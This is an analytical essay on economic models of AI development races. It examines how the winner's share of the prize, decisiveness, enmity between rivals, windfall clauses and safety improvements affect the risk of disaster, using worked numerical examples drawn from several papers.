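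The atomic bomb example is weak evidence for the paper's model. Physicists who learned that a bomb was feasible learned that the prize was real, not that a small lead would decide who got it. A more valuable prize would have hurried the project whether or not a small lead decided the winner. The United States also entered the war between the two periods, which raised the cost of losing. Open publication is better evidence about secrecy than about precautions, and the paper gives no measure of safety spending. Its dates also overlap, since it describes scientists publishing major results as late as 1942 but American scientists concealing theirs from about 1940.

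The paper's notes cite Daniel Ellsberg's claim that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. If he is right, something other than the race drove at least some of the risk-taking.

### Rivals who are far behind

Extra effort barely raises the chance of winning for a developer that is far behind, which suggests that it will give up. Hirshleifer gives an example in which the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, each unit of effort costs 1, and κ is 0.04. The first side spends about 66 and the second spends nothing, which leaves the second with a 7 percent chance of winning. Trying to catch up would not be worthwhile for the second side. Effort helps most when the sides are level, and even then another unit raises its chance by only 1 percentage point, which is worth exactly the 1 that the unit costs.

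In a race where improving performance reduces safety, a competitor that gives up takes full precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but they knew they were far behind the nuclear powers and were unwilling to risk a race. North Korea, which had greater enmity towards its rivals, did start a weapons programme. Being far behind may explain only part of this restraint, because the treaty also offered its members civilian nuclear technology, and a state that broke it risked retaliation.

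A developer that is far behind may also gamble. Suppose it is 0.5 behind at κ = 5, with a 7.6 percent chance of winning, and an untested method would raise or lower its performance by 0.5 with equal probability. If the method works, the developer draws level and has a 50 percent chance. If the method fails, the developer's chance drops to 0.7 percent. The average is about 25 percent, more than three times its original chance, although the method adds nothing to its performance on average. A leader that took the same gamble from 0.5 ahead would lower its chance from 92 to 75 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model excludes such gambles because states in it can change their performance but not the amount of luck.

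*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines when a laggard gives up and when it risks a disaster. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time, and the laggard may catch up. In each period, a state can deploy the most advanced version it can build, deploy a simpler version it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risking a disaster. The model assumes that enmity is below 1, so a disaster is always worse than losing.

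Take two states that are level but have not yet mastered the technology. If both wait, each expects to lose half the time, at an average cost of half its enmity. Deploying a simpler version now avoids that cost if the attempt ends the race, so it pays when

chance that the attempt ends the race × enmity / 2 > chance that it causes a disaster

*Safety Not Guaranteed* gives an example in which the simpler version has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and the most advanced version has an 11 percent chance. If an attempt with the simpler version has a 10 percent chance of ending the race, two level states both wait as long as their enmity is 0.2 or less.

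A laggard in this model has only crude technology, so it can compete immediately only by deploying its most advanced version, at the 11 percent risk. If enmity is moderate, or the crude version is unlikely to succeed, the laggard holds back. Catching up then raises the danger, because both states start to deploy. If enmity is high and the crude version has a decent chance of winning, the laggard deploys it immediately, and catching up lowers the danger because the laggard can get the same performance at a 1 percent risk. A leader facing such a laggard may also hurry, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. These comparisons use the safest equilibrium in each situation, so real states might do worse.

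This differs from Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations of public information, at κ = 5 and with certain victory, in which equal rivals are the most dangerous. The main reason is that the races end differently. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an attempt with a given version has some chance of success however far ahead the other side is, unless the leader wins first. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' contest, only relative performance counts, so a distant laggard gains little by cutting safety. For AI, much depends on whether an inferior system could still win by being deployed early. A state might gain a lasting military advantage that way, but a company probably could not gain a lasting advantage from a weaker model if its customers could easily switch.

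Helping a laggard catch up or a leader pull away is risky, because the models differ on whether either would raise or lower the danger. Their results on enmity are more consistent. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' race, lower enmity never makes states less safe, and in *Safety Not Guaranteed* it never raises the lowest risk that the states can reach. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggest that reducing enmity may work better than trying to change the gap between leader and laggard.

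## Shared prizes: market shares, rewards for the runner-up and pooled winnings

Enmity falls when the loser receives more of what the winner receives, so dividing the reward may make a race safer, depending on how it is divided. In many markets, several companies earn money at once, but each company's earnings still depend on how it compares with the others.

### When a market share works like a lottery ticket

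Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 100 and one is twice as capable as the other. If one supplier wins all the customers, with chances given by the raffle formula, the more capable developer has a two in three chance of earning 100, or 66.7 on average. If the customers instead split in proportion to capability, it earns 66.7 for certain.

If the developer cuts its testing and becomes three times as capable as its rival, its average earnings rise by 8.3 to 75 in both markets. A risk-neutral developer, which cares only about its average earnings, therefore has the same reason to cut testing in either market. This is true of any contest success function, because its result can be treated as either a chance of winning the whole reward or a share of it.

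The prize share π is 1 in both markets, although the second looks shared. Sharing reduces racing only if part of the reward does not depend on relative performance. If each developer receives 25 regardless and they compete for the remaining 50, π is 0.5 and the same cut in testing gains a developer 4.2 instead of 8.3. The guaranteed part might come from a government that always buys from two suppliers, or from each developer owning stock in the other.

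For this reason, a market split is weak evidence of the incentive behind it. Suppose two companies hold 60 and 40 percent of a market. π is 1 if customers divided themselves in proportion to performance, but only 0.2 if a rule gives 60 percent to whoever comes first and 40 percent to whoever comes second.

The two markets differ in one way that affects safety. Both systems go into use when customers divide between two suppliers, but only the winner's does when one supplier takes the whole market. The two markets give exactly the same incentive only if the danger does not depend on who wins, for example because it arises during development.

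### Risk-averse developers

Most people would rather have 50 for certain than an even chance of 100. One simple way to represent this is to value money at its square root, so that 50 is worth about 7.1 and an even chance of 100 is worth 5.

Suppose a small cut in safety moves one of two equal developers with these preferences from 50 to 51 percent. The value it expects rises by 2 percent if that figure is its chance of winning the whole market, but by only 1 percent if it is its market share. A disaster would wipe out everything in both cases, so the developer will accept about twice as much added risk of disaster when the winner takes the whole market as when the market is shared.

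Risk aversion also makes a payment to the loser more effective. If the winner gets 75 and the loser 25, a developer that values money at its square root faces the same temptation as a risk-neutral developer under a split of about 63 to 37. But risk aversion does not always restrain contestants. Gan notes, citing his earlier work with Stergios Skaperdas, that whether it raises or lowers effort depends on liability.

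Wealth can also discourage racing. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, models two teams whose use of AI makes everyone richer but also more likely to die. The loser consumes a fixed fraction of what the winner does. Rich people care less about further consumption than about staying alive. A 3 percent risk of death might be worth taking to double an income of $1,000 a year, but not to double one of $100,000. In the model, the teams therefore stop racing once they are rich enough.

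The leader may not stop increasing its use of AI until very late. In one of Currie's examples, the loser consumes 70 percent as much as the winner, but the two teams are so close that the leader has to keep using more AI to deter its rival. By the thesis's formula, the chance of survival falls to about 25 percent, while a planner acting for everyone would have stopped when it was 67 percent. Consumption also grows a millionfold in this example, so the figures show only that a generous payment to the loser may not be enough in a close race.

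### A two-developer example

A small model shows how prize share and decisiveness combine. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real market.

Two equal developers each choose how hard to push for performance at the expense of safety. Their pushes are c₁ and c₂, and θ is the quality of safety technology. The chance of no disaster is

exp(−(c₁² + c₂²) / 2θ²)

where exp(x) means e to the power x. A gentle push adds very little danger, and each further push adds more than the one before. If no disaster happens, each developer receives B and the winner also receives a bonus, Δ (in this example, Δ is money and not a gap in capability). The total reward is 2B + Δ, so the prize share is

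π = Δ / (2B + Δ)

The ratio form determines the winner, with each developer's push counting as its performance. Suppose both developers push at level c, and then one raises its push by a small amount ε.

1. Its chance of avoiding disaster falls by the fraction εc / θ².
2. Its chance of winning rises by εm / 4c. It expected to earn B + Δ/2, so its expected reward rises by the fraction επm / 2c.
3. It stops pushing when the two fractions are equal, which happens when c² = θ²mπ / 2.

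Putting that value back into the first formula gives

risk of disaster = 1 − exp(−mπ / 2)

| Prize share (π) | Winner and loser receive | Risk at m = 1 | Risk at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 and 0 | 39% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 75 and 25 | 22% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 62.5 and 37.5 | 12% | 22% |
| 0 | 50 and 50 | 0% | 0% |

In this example, the danger depends only on the product mπ, so a winner-take-all contest at m = 1 is exactly as dangerous as a 75/25 split at m = 2. The formula no longer applies when the prize share is small and m is above 4, because a developer would then do better not to push at all. The quality of safety technology, θ, doesn't affect the danger because developers respond to any improvement by pushing just enough harder to cancel it.

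The total size of the reward has no effect either, because doubling both payments doubles the value of winning and the amount a disaster destroys. A growing market therefore doesn't make this race more dangerous if the winner's and loser's payments grow in the same proportion. If both payments grow by the same amount, the race becomes safer. Adding 50 to each side of a 100/0 split gives 150/50, which lowers π from 1 to 0.5.

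Both developers also gain from sharing. At m = 1, each expects to earn 30 when the winner takes everything and 39 under the 75/25 split, because the split makes the market more likely to survive. Both would agree to share if they could sign before the race began and trust each other to keep the agreement.

### Prize share in a race over months

Gan's model includes the prize share in a more detailed race. The race starts when AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. In the baseline, three developers each use half for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for serving customers, and they finish in 18 months.

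Having a capable system carries some risk every month, and training a more capable one carries some risk at every step up. Safety research builds knowledge that lowers both risks. A developer that slows down knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. In the baseline, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra time, so delay reduces the total risk.

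The difference form determines the winner, with arrival dates as the measure of performance. At the baseline κ of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A developer one year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

If there is no catastrophe, every developer keeps a stake in the industry and the winner also receives a prize. At π = 0.5 the prize is worth three stakes, so the winner gets two thirds of the total and each of the others gets one sixth.

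Gan measures danger by adding up the risk over the whole race. This sum, the cumulative hazard H, gives a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). V is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H when all N developers slow down together. A developer that arrives one month earlier, while its rivals stay as they are, makes three changes to its prospects:

- It gets its reward a month sooner, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate.
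- It improves its odds of winning, which is worth κπ(N − 1) / N.
- It raises the cumulative hazard by V / N, because its own system contributes only one Nth of the danger.

The gains equal the cost, after multiplying everything by N, when

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three developers and r at 0.25 percent, the right side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if the month is worth at least that much. If the three set a common pace to maximize their joint earnings, they would slow down until V fell to 0.25 percent, because moving together doesn't change anyone's odds.

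| Conditions | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (π = 0.5, κ = 0.075) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| π reduced to 0.25, or κ halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| π raised to 0.75, or κ doubled | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Speed does not affect who wins (κ = 0) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

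Halving κ has the same effect as halving π because the condition contains only their product. Doubling κ is a larger change than raising π to 0.75, but both push developers to the model's ceiling of 95 percent, where no computing power is left for customers. The ceiling is why raising the prize share from the baseline adds only 6 percentage points of risk, while lowering it removes 26.

Even at π = 0.25, the risk is far above the 12 percent that remains when speed does not affect who wins. Sharing alone would provide most of the benefit of a common pace only if the developers shared almost everything.

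These results depend on untested assumptions. Gan calls the inputs illustrative, and the work is a preprint. The 18 months and the 75 percent risk are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, taken from a worked example. Gan also assumes that developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then solves for the κ that would make them choose that share. This determines only the product κπ, so the model cannot show whether decisiveness or the size of the prize makes developers hurry.

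The answer also depends on the assumed danger. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, developers need less reason to go at the assumed speed. Under Gan's condition, a year's lead would then multiply a developer's odds by only about 1.12. Below a full-speed risk of about 12 percent, no value of κ fits, because impatience and counting only a third of its own danger would already push each developer past the assumed speed. The preprint cites surveys in which AI researchers' median risk estimates are 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates do not assume a race at full speed.

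Competition for the prize also explains less of the danger when the full-speed risk is 25 percent rather than 75 percent. Gan compares racing with the common pace and calculates how much of the gap in risk would close if speed no longer affected who won. This change closes 91 percent of a 69-point gap when the full-speed risk is 75 percent, and 69 percent of a 21-point gap when it is 25 percent. If each developer already had to count all the danger it creates, the same change would close only 39 and 20 percent of the original gaps. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap in the high-risk case and 44 percent in the low-risk case.

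A lower prize share may have an unwelcome effect when only one developer decides to be careful. With three developers, if one slows down slightly, the other two slow down when the prize share π is above 0.5 and speed up when it is below. Their chances of winning have risen from a third towards a half, where a further lead is worth more, but they also have more to lose from a catastrophe. The potential loss has the stronger effect when the prize is large, and the better odds have the stronger effect when it is small. The baseline π is 0.5, exactly on the boundary. If one developer slows down drastically at that prize share, the others also slow down, from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent.

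### When a second prize increases effort

Economists who design contests usually want contestants to try harder. Splitting the prize achieves this in some cases, but the standard result is that it does not when there are two contestants. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) models two employees whose output depends on effort and luck. Their effort depends on the difference between the two prizes, so raising both prizes by the same amount makes the contest more attractive to enter but does not make anyone work harder. In a race that could end in disaster for every contestant, the same increase makes them more careful, because they would all have more to lose.

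Three or more contestants can behave differently from two, because a second prize gives people something to compete for even if they have little hope of coming first. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, studied contests in which the greatest effort always wins and contestants know only their own ability. A second prize encourages contestants of middling ability but discourages the most able, who can now settle for second place. A single prize produces the most total effort if each unit of effort is no harder than the one before. If each unit is harder than the one before, several prizes can produce more.

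Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) reached a stronger result in *Turning Up the Heat*. When contestants are equally able and each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, more unequal prizes lower average effort. Average effort is highest when everyone receives the same prize except the person who comes last, who receives nothing.

In an example with three equal contestants, the prizes add up to 1 and an effort of x lowers a contestant's payoff by x². With one prize, the average effort is 0.50 and the highest of the three efforts averages 0.75. With two prizes of a half, the average effort rises to 0.56, but the highest falls to 0.67 on average. If effort stands for cutting safety and only the winner's system goes into use, the second prize makes the contest safer even though the average contestant cuts more.

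Luck makes a second prize less likely to increase effort. If the difference form picks the winner from three equal developers and then the runner-up from the other two, splitting a single prize equally between first and second place reduces the reward for a small improvement by three eighths. Splitting the prize therefore risks raising effort mainly when the best performer is nearly certain to win, there are at least three competitors, and the one in last place gets much less than the rest.

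### Pledging the winnings in advance

A windfall clause, the pledge to good causes described earlier, makes winning less important even if it pays the losers nothing, because a developer values a donation equally whether the money comes from itself or its rival.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, which uses Armstrong and colleagues' race, the effect depends on τ, the fraction pledged, and on how much developers value the causes. A quantity called donation enmity, d, is 0 if they value the donation as highly as winning and 1 if they find it as bad as a disaster. The clause changes enmity from e to

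e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

Suppose a leader has a capability gap of 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4. If both developers pledge half and d is 0.4, enmity falls to 0.31 and the leader's safety rises to 0.64. A safe victory is worth 20 percent less to the winner but is much more likely. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.51, and the laggard's from 0.20 to 0.35.

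The leader would prefer a larger pledge. Its best choice is the smallest pledge that brings full safety, 71 percent in this case, which raises its payoff to 0.71. When developers know each other's capabilities, some pledge can make everyone better off as long as

d ≤ 1 / (1 + s)

where s is the leader's safety without the clause. A leader that would take full precautions anyway has no reason to sign, because it would give up money for no extra safety.

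Developers can also sign before they know who is ahead. With two developers, an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range of 2, they gain from pledging everything if d is below about 0.4, because each expects a payoff of about 0.58 without the clause and is certain of 1 − d with it. Developers in more dangerous races have more to gain from the clause, so they would sign even if they liked the causes less. In some of these races, they would sign even though they would rather see a rival win than make the donation.

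In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This stops anyone from enjoying the extra safety without making a pledge, but it also lets any one competitor block the agreement. Some competitors may be states, or companies under different legal systems, and the paper leaves agreements across borders to later research.

The winner must then pay, and the paper acknowledges that a company with an enormous windfall may be able to obstruct the courts. It also finds that developers rarely want to leave a clause they agreed to early after learning who is ahead, and argues that this makes the pledge credible. But that finding covers the period before anyone has won. Once the race has ended safely, the winner has already benefited from everyone's caution and would keep more by breaking its promise. If the other developers expect this, the clause no longer reduces enmity.

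Luck would somewhat reduce the pledge needed for full precautions. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version with κ = 10, an enmity of 1 and d = 0.4, two equal developers would take full precautions if they pledged about 87 percent of their winnings, rather than all of them.

### Paying whoever comes second

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives the follower a direct share of the winnings. Two players decide when to deploy an AI system that would be worth V if it turned out to be safe. The chance that it is safe is q. Deploying it costs I, a disaster would cost each player D, and S is the share of V that goes to the follower. The expected payoffs are

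leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

follower: SqV − (1 − q)D

The disaster term cancels when a player compares leading with following, and leading is better once V is above

I / ((1 − 2S)q)

This threshold rises as the prize share, 1 − 2S, falls. The leader's own payoff is positive only when V is above a second threshold, which does depend on D. The table uses invented values of I = 10, q = 0.8 and D = 200.

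| Follower's share | Leading is better than following when V exceeds | Leading has a positive expected payoff when V exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 25% | 25 | 83.3 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 104.2 |
| 44.4% | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| 50% | Never | 125 |

When V is between the two figures, each player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. The paper calls this range the suicide region. A small payment to the follower delays deployment but doesn't necessarily shrink the region. Giving the follower a 25 percent share widens it from 50 to 58, because the leader earns less from a safe system.

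The region closes when the follower's share reaches

S = (1 − q)D / (I + 2(1 − q)D)

In the example, this is 44.4 percent, which corresponds to a prize share of only 0.11. At that point, the players also wait until deployment is worthwhile for them jointly.

The prize has to be shared this evenly because holding back does not make a disaster less likely in this comparison. The only reason to let the other player go first is to avoid the deployment cost I, and sharing helps by making that cost large compared with the prize. If I were 1 instead of 10, the follower would need a 49.4 percent share. If deployment were free, both players would rush to deploy under anything short of an equal split. In the two-developer example above, by contrast, a developer that pushes less hard makes a disaster less likely, so a 75/25 split lowers the risk from 39 to 22 percent.

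Which of these is closer to AI development depends on whether developers would use a delay to make the system safer. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, safety research raises q over time, but the thresholds compare leading and following at a single moment. The paper leaves the value of waiting to future research, so its results probably understate the effect a shared prize could have when developers still have useful safety work to do.

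The paper also suggests making the leader deposit money that it would forfeit by deploying without independent safety certification. In the paper's formula, though, the leader loses the deposit only if the system is unsafe. If the winnings were not shared, the deposit in the example would have to be 400, twice the disaster's cost to one player, to delay deployment until the two players combined would gain from it. If the follower received 25 percent of the winnings, a deposit of 175 would have the same effect. Real deposits could cover only disasters that society survives, since no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin.

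Both remedies face the same enforcement problem as the windfall clause, but it is more severe. The paper assumes that S is close to zero because whoever deploys safe AGI first will dominate everyone else. An institution could make such a winner hand over 44 percent of its gains only if it kept its power after the race.

Sharing also fails to stop a developer from rushing when it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. If a disaster would mean a loss of 200, deploying first reduces its expected loss by 20, which is more than the deployment cost of 10. It would therefore deploy first even if the two split the winnings equally. If each developer thinks its own system is safer, both rush, and they rush more when they fear a disaster more.

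## What a safety improvement does under each reward structure

In the two-developer example, better safety technology did not change the risk, because both developers pushed just hard enough to cancel any improvement. Under other assumptions, a better technique can lower the risk by less than expected, or even raise it, including when a developer has no rival.

### One developer and no rival

Suppose a single developer decides how capable to make its system. C is the system's capability, measured by what it is worth to the developer, and S is the quality of safety technology. The chance of avoiding a disaster is

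e^(−C/S)

The developer receives C + k if there is no disaster and 0 if there is one. The constant k is how much better the developer considers having no AI system than having a disaster, so k is 0 if it considers the two equally bad.

One more unit of capability raises the developer's reward by the fraction 1 / (C + k) and lowers its chance of survival by the fraction 1 / S. The developer stops when these are equal, at

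C = S − k

or at zero if S is smaller than k. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster.

| Quality of safety technology (S) | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 1, no benefit from capability above 3 | k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| 2 | 63% | 39% | 39% | 78% |
| 4 | 63% | 53% | 53% | 71% |
| 8 | 63% | 58% | 31% | 68% |
| 16 | 63% | 61% | 17% | 65% |

When k is 0 and S doubles, the developer doubles its capability, C, and the risk stays at 63 percent. When k is 1 and S rises from 2 to 4, the developer triples its capability, from 1 to 3, and the risk rises from 39 to 53 percent. If it had kept its capability at 1, the risk would have fallen to 22 percent, so the offset fraction is about 1.8. The stopping rule requires C + k to double when S doubles, so with k fixed at 1, C has to more than double. Better safety technology lowers the risk only when k is negative, meaning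 the developer would prefer a disaster to no AI.

Better safety technology lets a developer reach a higher capability at the same risk. When S rises from 2 to 4, a developer that insists on a 99 percent chance of survival can raise its capability from 0.02 to 0.04, while one that accepts a 50 percent chance can go from 1.4 to 2.8. The improvement is therefore worth most to a developer that takes large risks. Every developer gains from it, even when the risk goes up. At k = 1, a developer's expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9 with the same change in S. But when the risk goes up, people who would suffer from a disaster and get none of the reward are worse off.

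Economists reason about drivers in the same way. *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, describes a driver who weighs the risk of an accident against the time saved and enjoyment gained by driving hard. In its example, the driver accepts a 50 percent risk. Safety features twice as good would cut this to 25 percent if the driver changed nothing, but the driver drives twice as hard, so the risk stays at 50 percent. The chapter adds that the result depends on the driver's preferences, and that only data can settle the size of the effect.

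The results change if extra capability eventually stops being useful. In the table's fourth column, the risk rises until the developer reaches a capability of 3, and every later safety improvement lowers it. Aviation has probably followed a similar path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first ones, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was safe enough for mass travel, further improvements made each flight safer, because passengers gain very little from pilots taking more risks. In practice, the benefits of capability probably level off gradually, in which case the developer always offsets a little of each safety improvement by pursuing more capability.

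Developers also need time to respond to a new safety technique. Until a developer has trained and released a more capable system, the technique lowers the risk by its full amount. A study that measures the risk soon after the technique is introduced will therefore underestimate the offset fraction.

### Adding a rival

In the two-developer example, the danger depends on each developer's push divided by θ, the quality of safety technology. If θ rises by 20 percent and both developers push 20 percent harder, the danger stays the same. In the ratio form, their chances of winning also stay the same, because they depend only on the ratio of the two pushes. Each developer then faces the same choice as before the improvement, so neither wants to change its push again. The harder push therefore cancels the whole safety gain, an offset fraction of 1, at every prize share.

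The difference form gives a worse result. There, an extra 0.1 of push improves a developer's chances by the same amount whether both developers are pushing gently or hard. Balancing this gain against the added danger gives a push of θ²κπ / 2 and

risk of disaster = 1 − exp(−κ²π²θ² / 4)

where κ is decisiveness and π is the prize share. The push now rises with the square of θ, so a 20 percent improvement in safety technology makes both developers push 44 percent harder. The table gives the results for κ = 1.

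| Prize share (π) | Risk at θ = 1 | Risk at θ = 1.2 if developers pushed no harder | Risk at θ = 1.2 after they respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 16% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 6.1% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

The offset fraction is about 2.3 when the winner takes everything and 2.4 when the prize share is 0.25. The safety improvement backfires in both cases, but sharing the prize limits the damage to less than 1 percentage point instead of 8.

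The improvement backfires because it helps most at high levels of push. When θ rises from 1 to 1.2, a developer pushing at 0.1 can push 0.02 harder without extra danger, while one pushing at 1 can push 0.2 harder. If the improvement instead let every developer push harder by the same amount without extra danger, the offset fraction in the difference form would be exactly 1. To predict a safety technique's effect, one would need to know how much it helps at each level of performance and how a lead in performance turns into a reward.

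Modeling Cooperation found that safety improvements could also backfire in its web tool, but considers this highly unlikely in practice. In that model, total risk rises only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines the winner. Both conditions hold in the two-developer example when it uses the difference form.

The result changes a lot if the technique doesn't work at every level. For example, a new safety technique might work only on systems pushed to 0.5 or less. With κ and π both at 1, the developers are already at 0.5, and they stay there because pushing further would lose them the benefit of the technique. The risk falls from 22 to 16 percent. This case is plausible because techniques that work on today's systems may well fail on stronger ones. The formula for winning generally matters less, since better safety technology also raised the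 risk for a single developer with something to lose.

### When developers reach a performance ceiling

Developers at their performance ceiling cannot use a safety improvement to raise performance further, so they keep its benefit. Suppose neither developer in the two-developer example can exceed a performance of 0.5. The table uses the ratio form with m = 1.

| Quality of safety technology (θ) | Risk when the winner takes everything (π = 1) | Risk at π = 0.25 | Risk at π = 0.1 |
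|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 12% | 4.9% |
| 1.2 | 16% | 12% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | 11% | 11% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

When the winner takes everything, the developers would choose a push of 0.71, but the ceiling limits them to 0.5. When a safety improvement raises θ from 1 to 1.2, they stay at 0.5 and the risk falls from 22 to 16 percent, so the offset fraction is 0. At a prize share of 0.25, they start at 0.35, well below the ceiling. The same improvement would lower their risk from 12 to 8 percent if they stayed at 0.35, but they raise their push to 0.42 and the risk remains 12 percent, so the offset fraction is 1.

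A more concentrated prize can therefore both raise the risk and reduce the offset fraction. Someone who judged these contests by how well safety research worked would prefer the winner-take-all contest, even though it is more dangerous both before and after the improvement.

Sharing the prize and improving safety technology are also partial substitutes. Lowering the prize share from 1 to 0.25 reduces risk by 10 percentage points at θ = 1 but by only 4 at θ = 1.2. Above about θ = 1.4, the same change has no effect on risk because developers push to the ceiling at either prize share. An equal split would still reduce risk, since neither developer would then gain anything by pushing.

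Small safety improvements may not reduce the risk when developers are careful. At a prize share of 0.25, θ has to rise by about 41 percent before the risk falls. Modeling Cooperation found the same pattern in its tool, where total safety rises only once safety is cheap enough for companies to reach the ceiling. It concludes that only the largest improvements are sure to help when developers are somewhat safety-conscious.

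### Better safety research in a race over months

When safety research became 25 percent more productive, the three racing developers in Gan's model offset about a quarter of the gain. The table also covers larger improvements, with the prize share and decisiveness held at baseline.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at the original pace | Computing power spent on capability after they respond | Risk after they respond | Part of the gain given back |
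|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

The part of the gain that developers give back rises and then falls because they reach the model's 95 percent ceiling when productivity doubles and have to keep the rest.

Developers also go faster when safety research becomes less productive, because they learn less from each month of waiting. If it were only three quarters as productive, the risk at the original pace would be 86 percent, but the developers would go as fast as they could, which would raise the risk to 89 percent.

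Developers that agree on a common pace also speed up when safety research improves. When safety research is 1.25 times as productive as in the baseline, they increase the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 0.06 to 0.22 percent, and their risk falls from 5.8 to 4.9 percent. They speed up because their slow pace has already let safety research remove most of the danger, and better research leaves even less for another month of delay to remove. A 10 percent rise in productivity reduces the value of another month of delay by 33 percent at the common pace, compared with 2 percent at the racing pace.

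The same 1.25-fold improvement lowers the risk by about 9 percentage points in the race, 2 when speed does not affect who wins, and 1 when developers agree on a common pace. As in the example with a ceiling, risk falls most in the most dangerous contest. Developers who agree on a pace still face far less risk than racing developers whose safety research is twice as productive. Gan does not vary the prize share and the productivity of safety research together, so we cannot tell from these results how the offset fraction changes as the prize is shared.

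Requiring developers to do more safety research has a similar effect to making that research more productive. If every developer had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, racing developers would raise the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent and leave none for customers. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. If the developers also kept to a common pace, it would fall to 4 percent.

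Gan uses these figures to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, such audits can lower the risk by increasing safety work or making it more productive, but developers still gain as much as before from arriving first. The model does not cover how well the audits would work.

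### Cheaper computing power and subsidies

A government might give AI developers cheap computing power in the hope that they would use some of it to improve safety. Jensen and colleagues studied when this would work. In their model, the exponents α and β set how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with the computing power used for each. Here θ is again the steepness of the tradeoff between performance and safety, not the quality of safety technology.

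Suppose computing power becomes cheap enough that two identical developers each use four times as much for both safety and performance. If α and β are both 0.5, the extra safety work doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster. Performance also doubles, which divides those odds by 2^θ. When θ is 1, the two effects cancel. When θ is 0.5, a 90 percent chance of being safe rises to about 93 percent, and when θ is 1.5, it drops to about 86 percent.

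Jensen and colleagues find the same dividing line when developers choose their own spending. Cheaper computing power makes identical developers safer only if

θ < α / β

If θ is above this threshold, making computing power more expensive improves safety, because developers cut back on performance more than on safety. This result comes from solving the model for many combinations of values, so it is a pattern and not a proof.

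The value of θ for advanced AI is unknown. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Bai and colleagues (2022), in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. This is a hopeful sign, but avoiding harmful answers in a test is much easier than avoiding the kind of disaster described in the contest model.

A better safety technique raises A, the constant in their equations that sets how much safety a given effort produces. The table below shows the effect of doubling A when α = β = 0.5, θ = 1, and developers lose only the prize in a disaster. The second column changes their model by guaranteeing each developer a quarter of the total reward.

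| | Winner takes everything | Half the reward depends on winning |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's risk before the improvement | 10% | 7.7% |
| After it, if they changed nothing | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| After it, once they respond | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Offset fraction | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Sharing the prize is again associated with lower risk and a slightly larger offset fraction, this time without any ceiling. When the winner takes everything, developers increase the computing power they use for performance by about 17 percent and cut what they use for safety by about 29 percent. Economists call such a cut crowding out. A developer may do less of its own safety work because somebody else has made safety easier to achieve, whether or not it also pushes for more performance.

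Offering cheap computing power to only one developer can raise or lower the risk of disaster. In an example from Jensen and colleagues, a growing discount for one of two developers at first makes a disaster more likely, as long as θ is not too low. A large enough discount makes a disaster very unlikely, because the other developer can no longer compete and the favoured one can stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety. This assumes that the favoured developer cares about performance only as a way to win. If it valued a more capable system for its own sake, it might spend the savings on performance instead.

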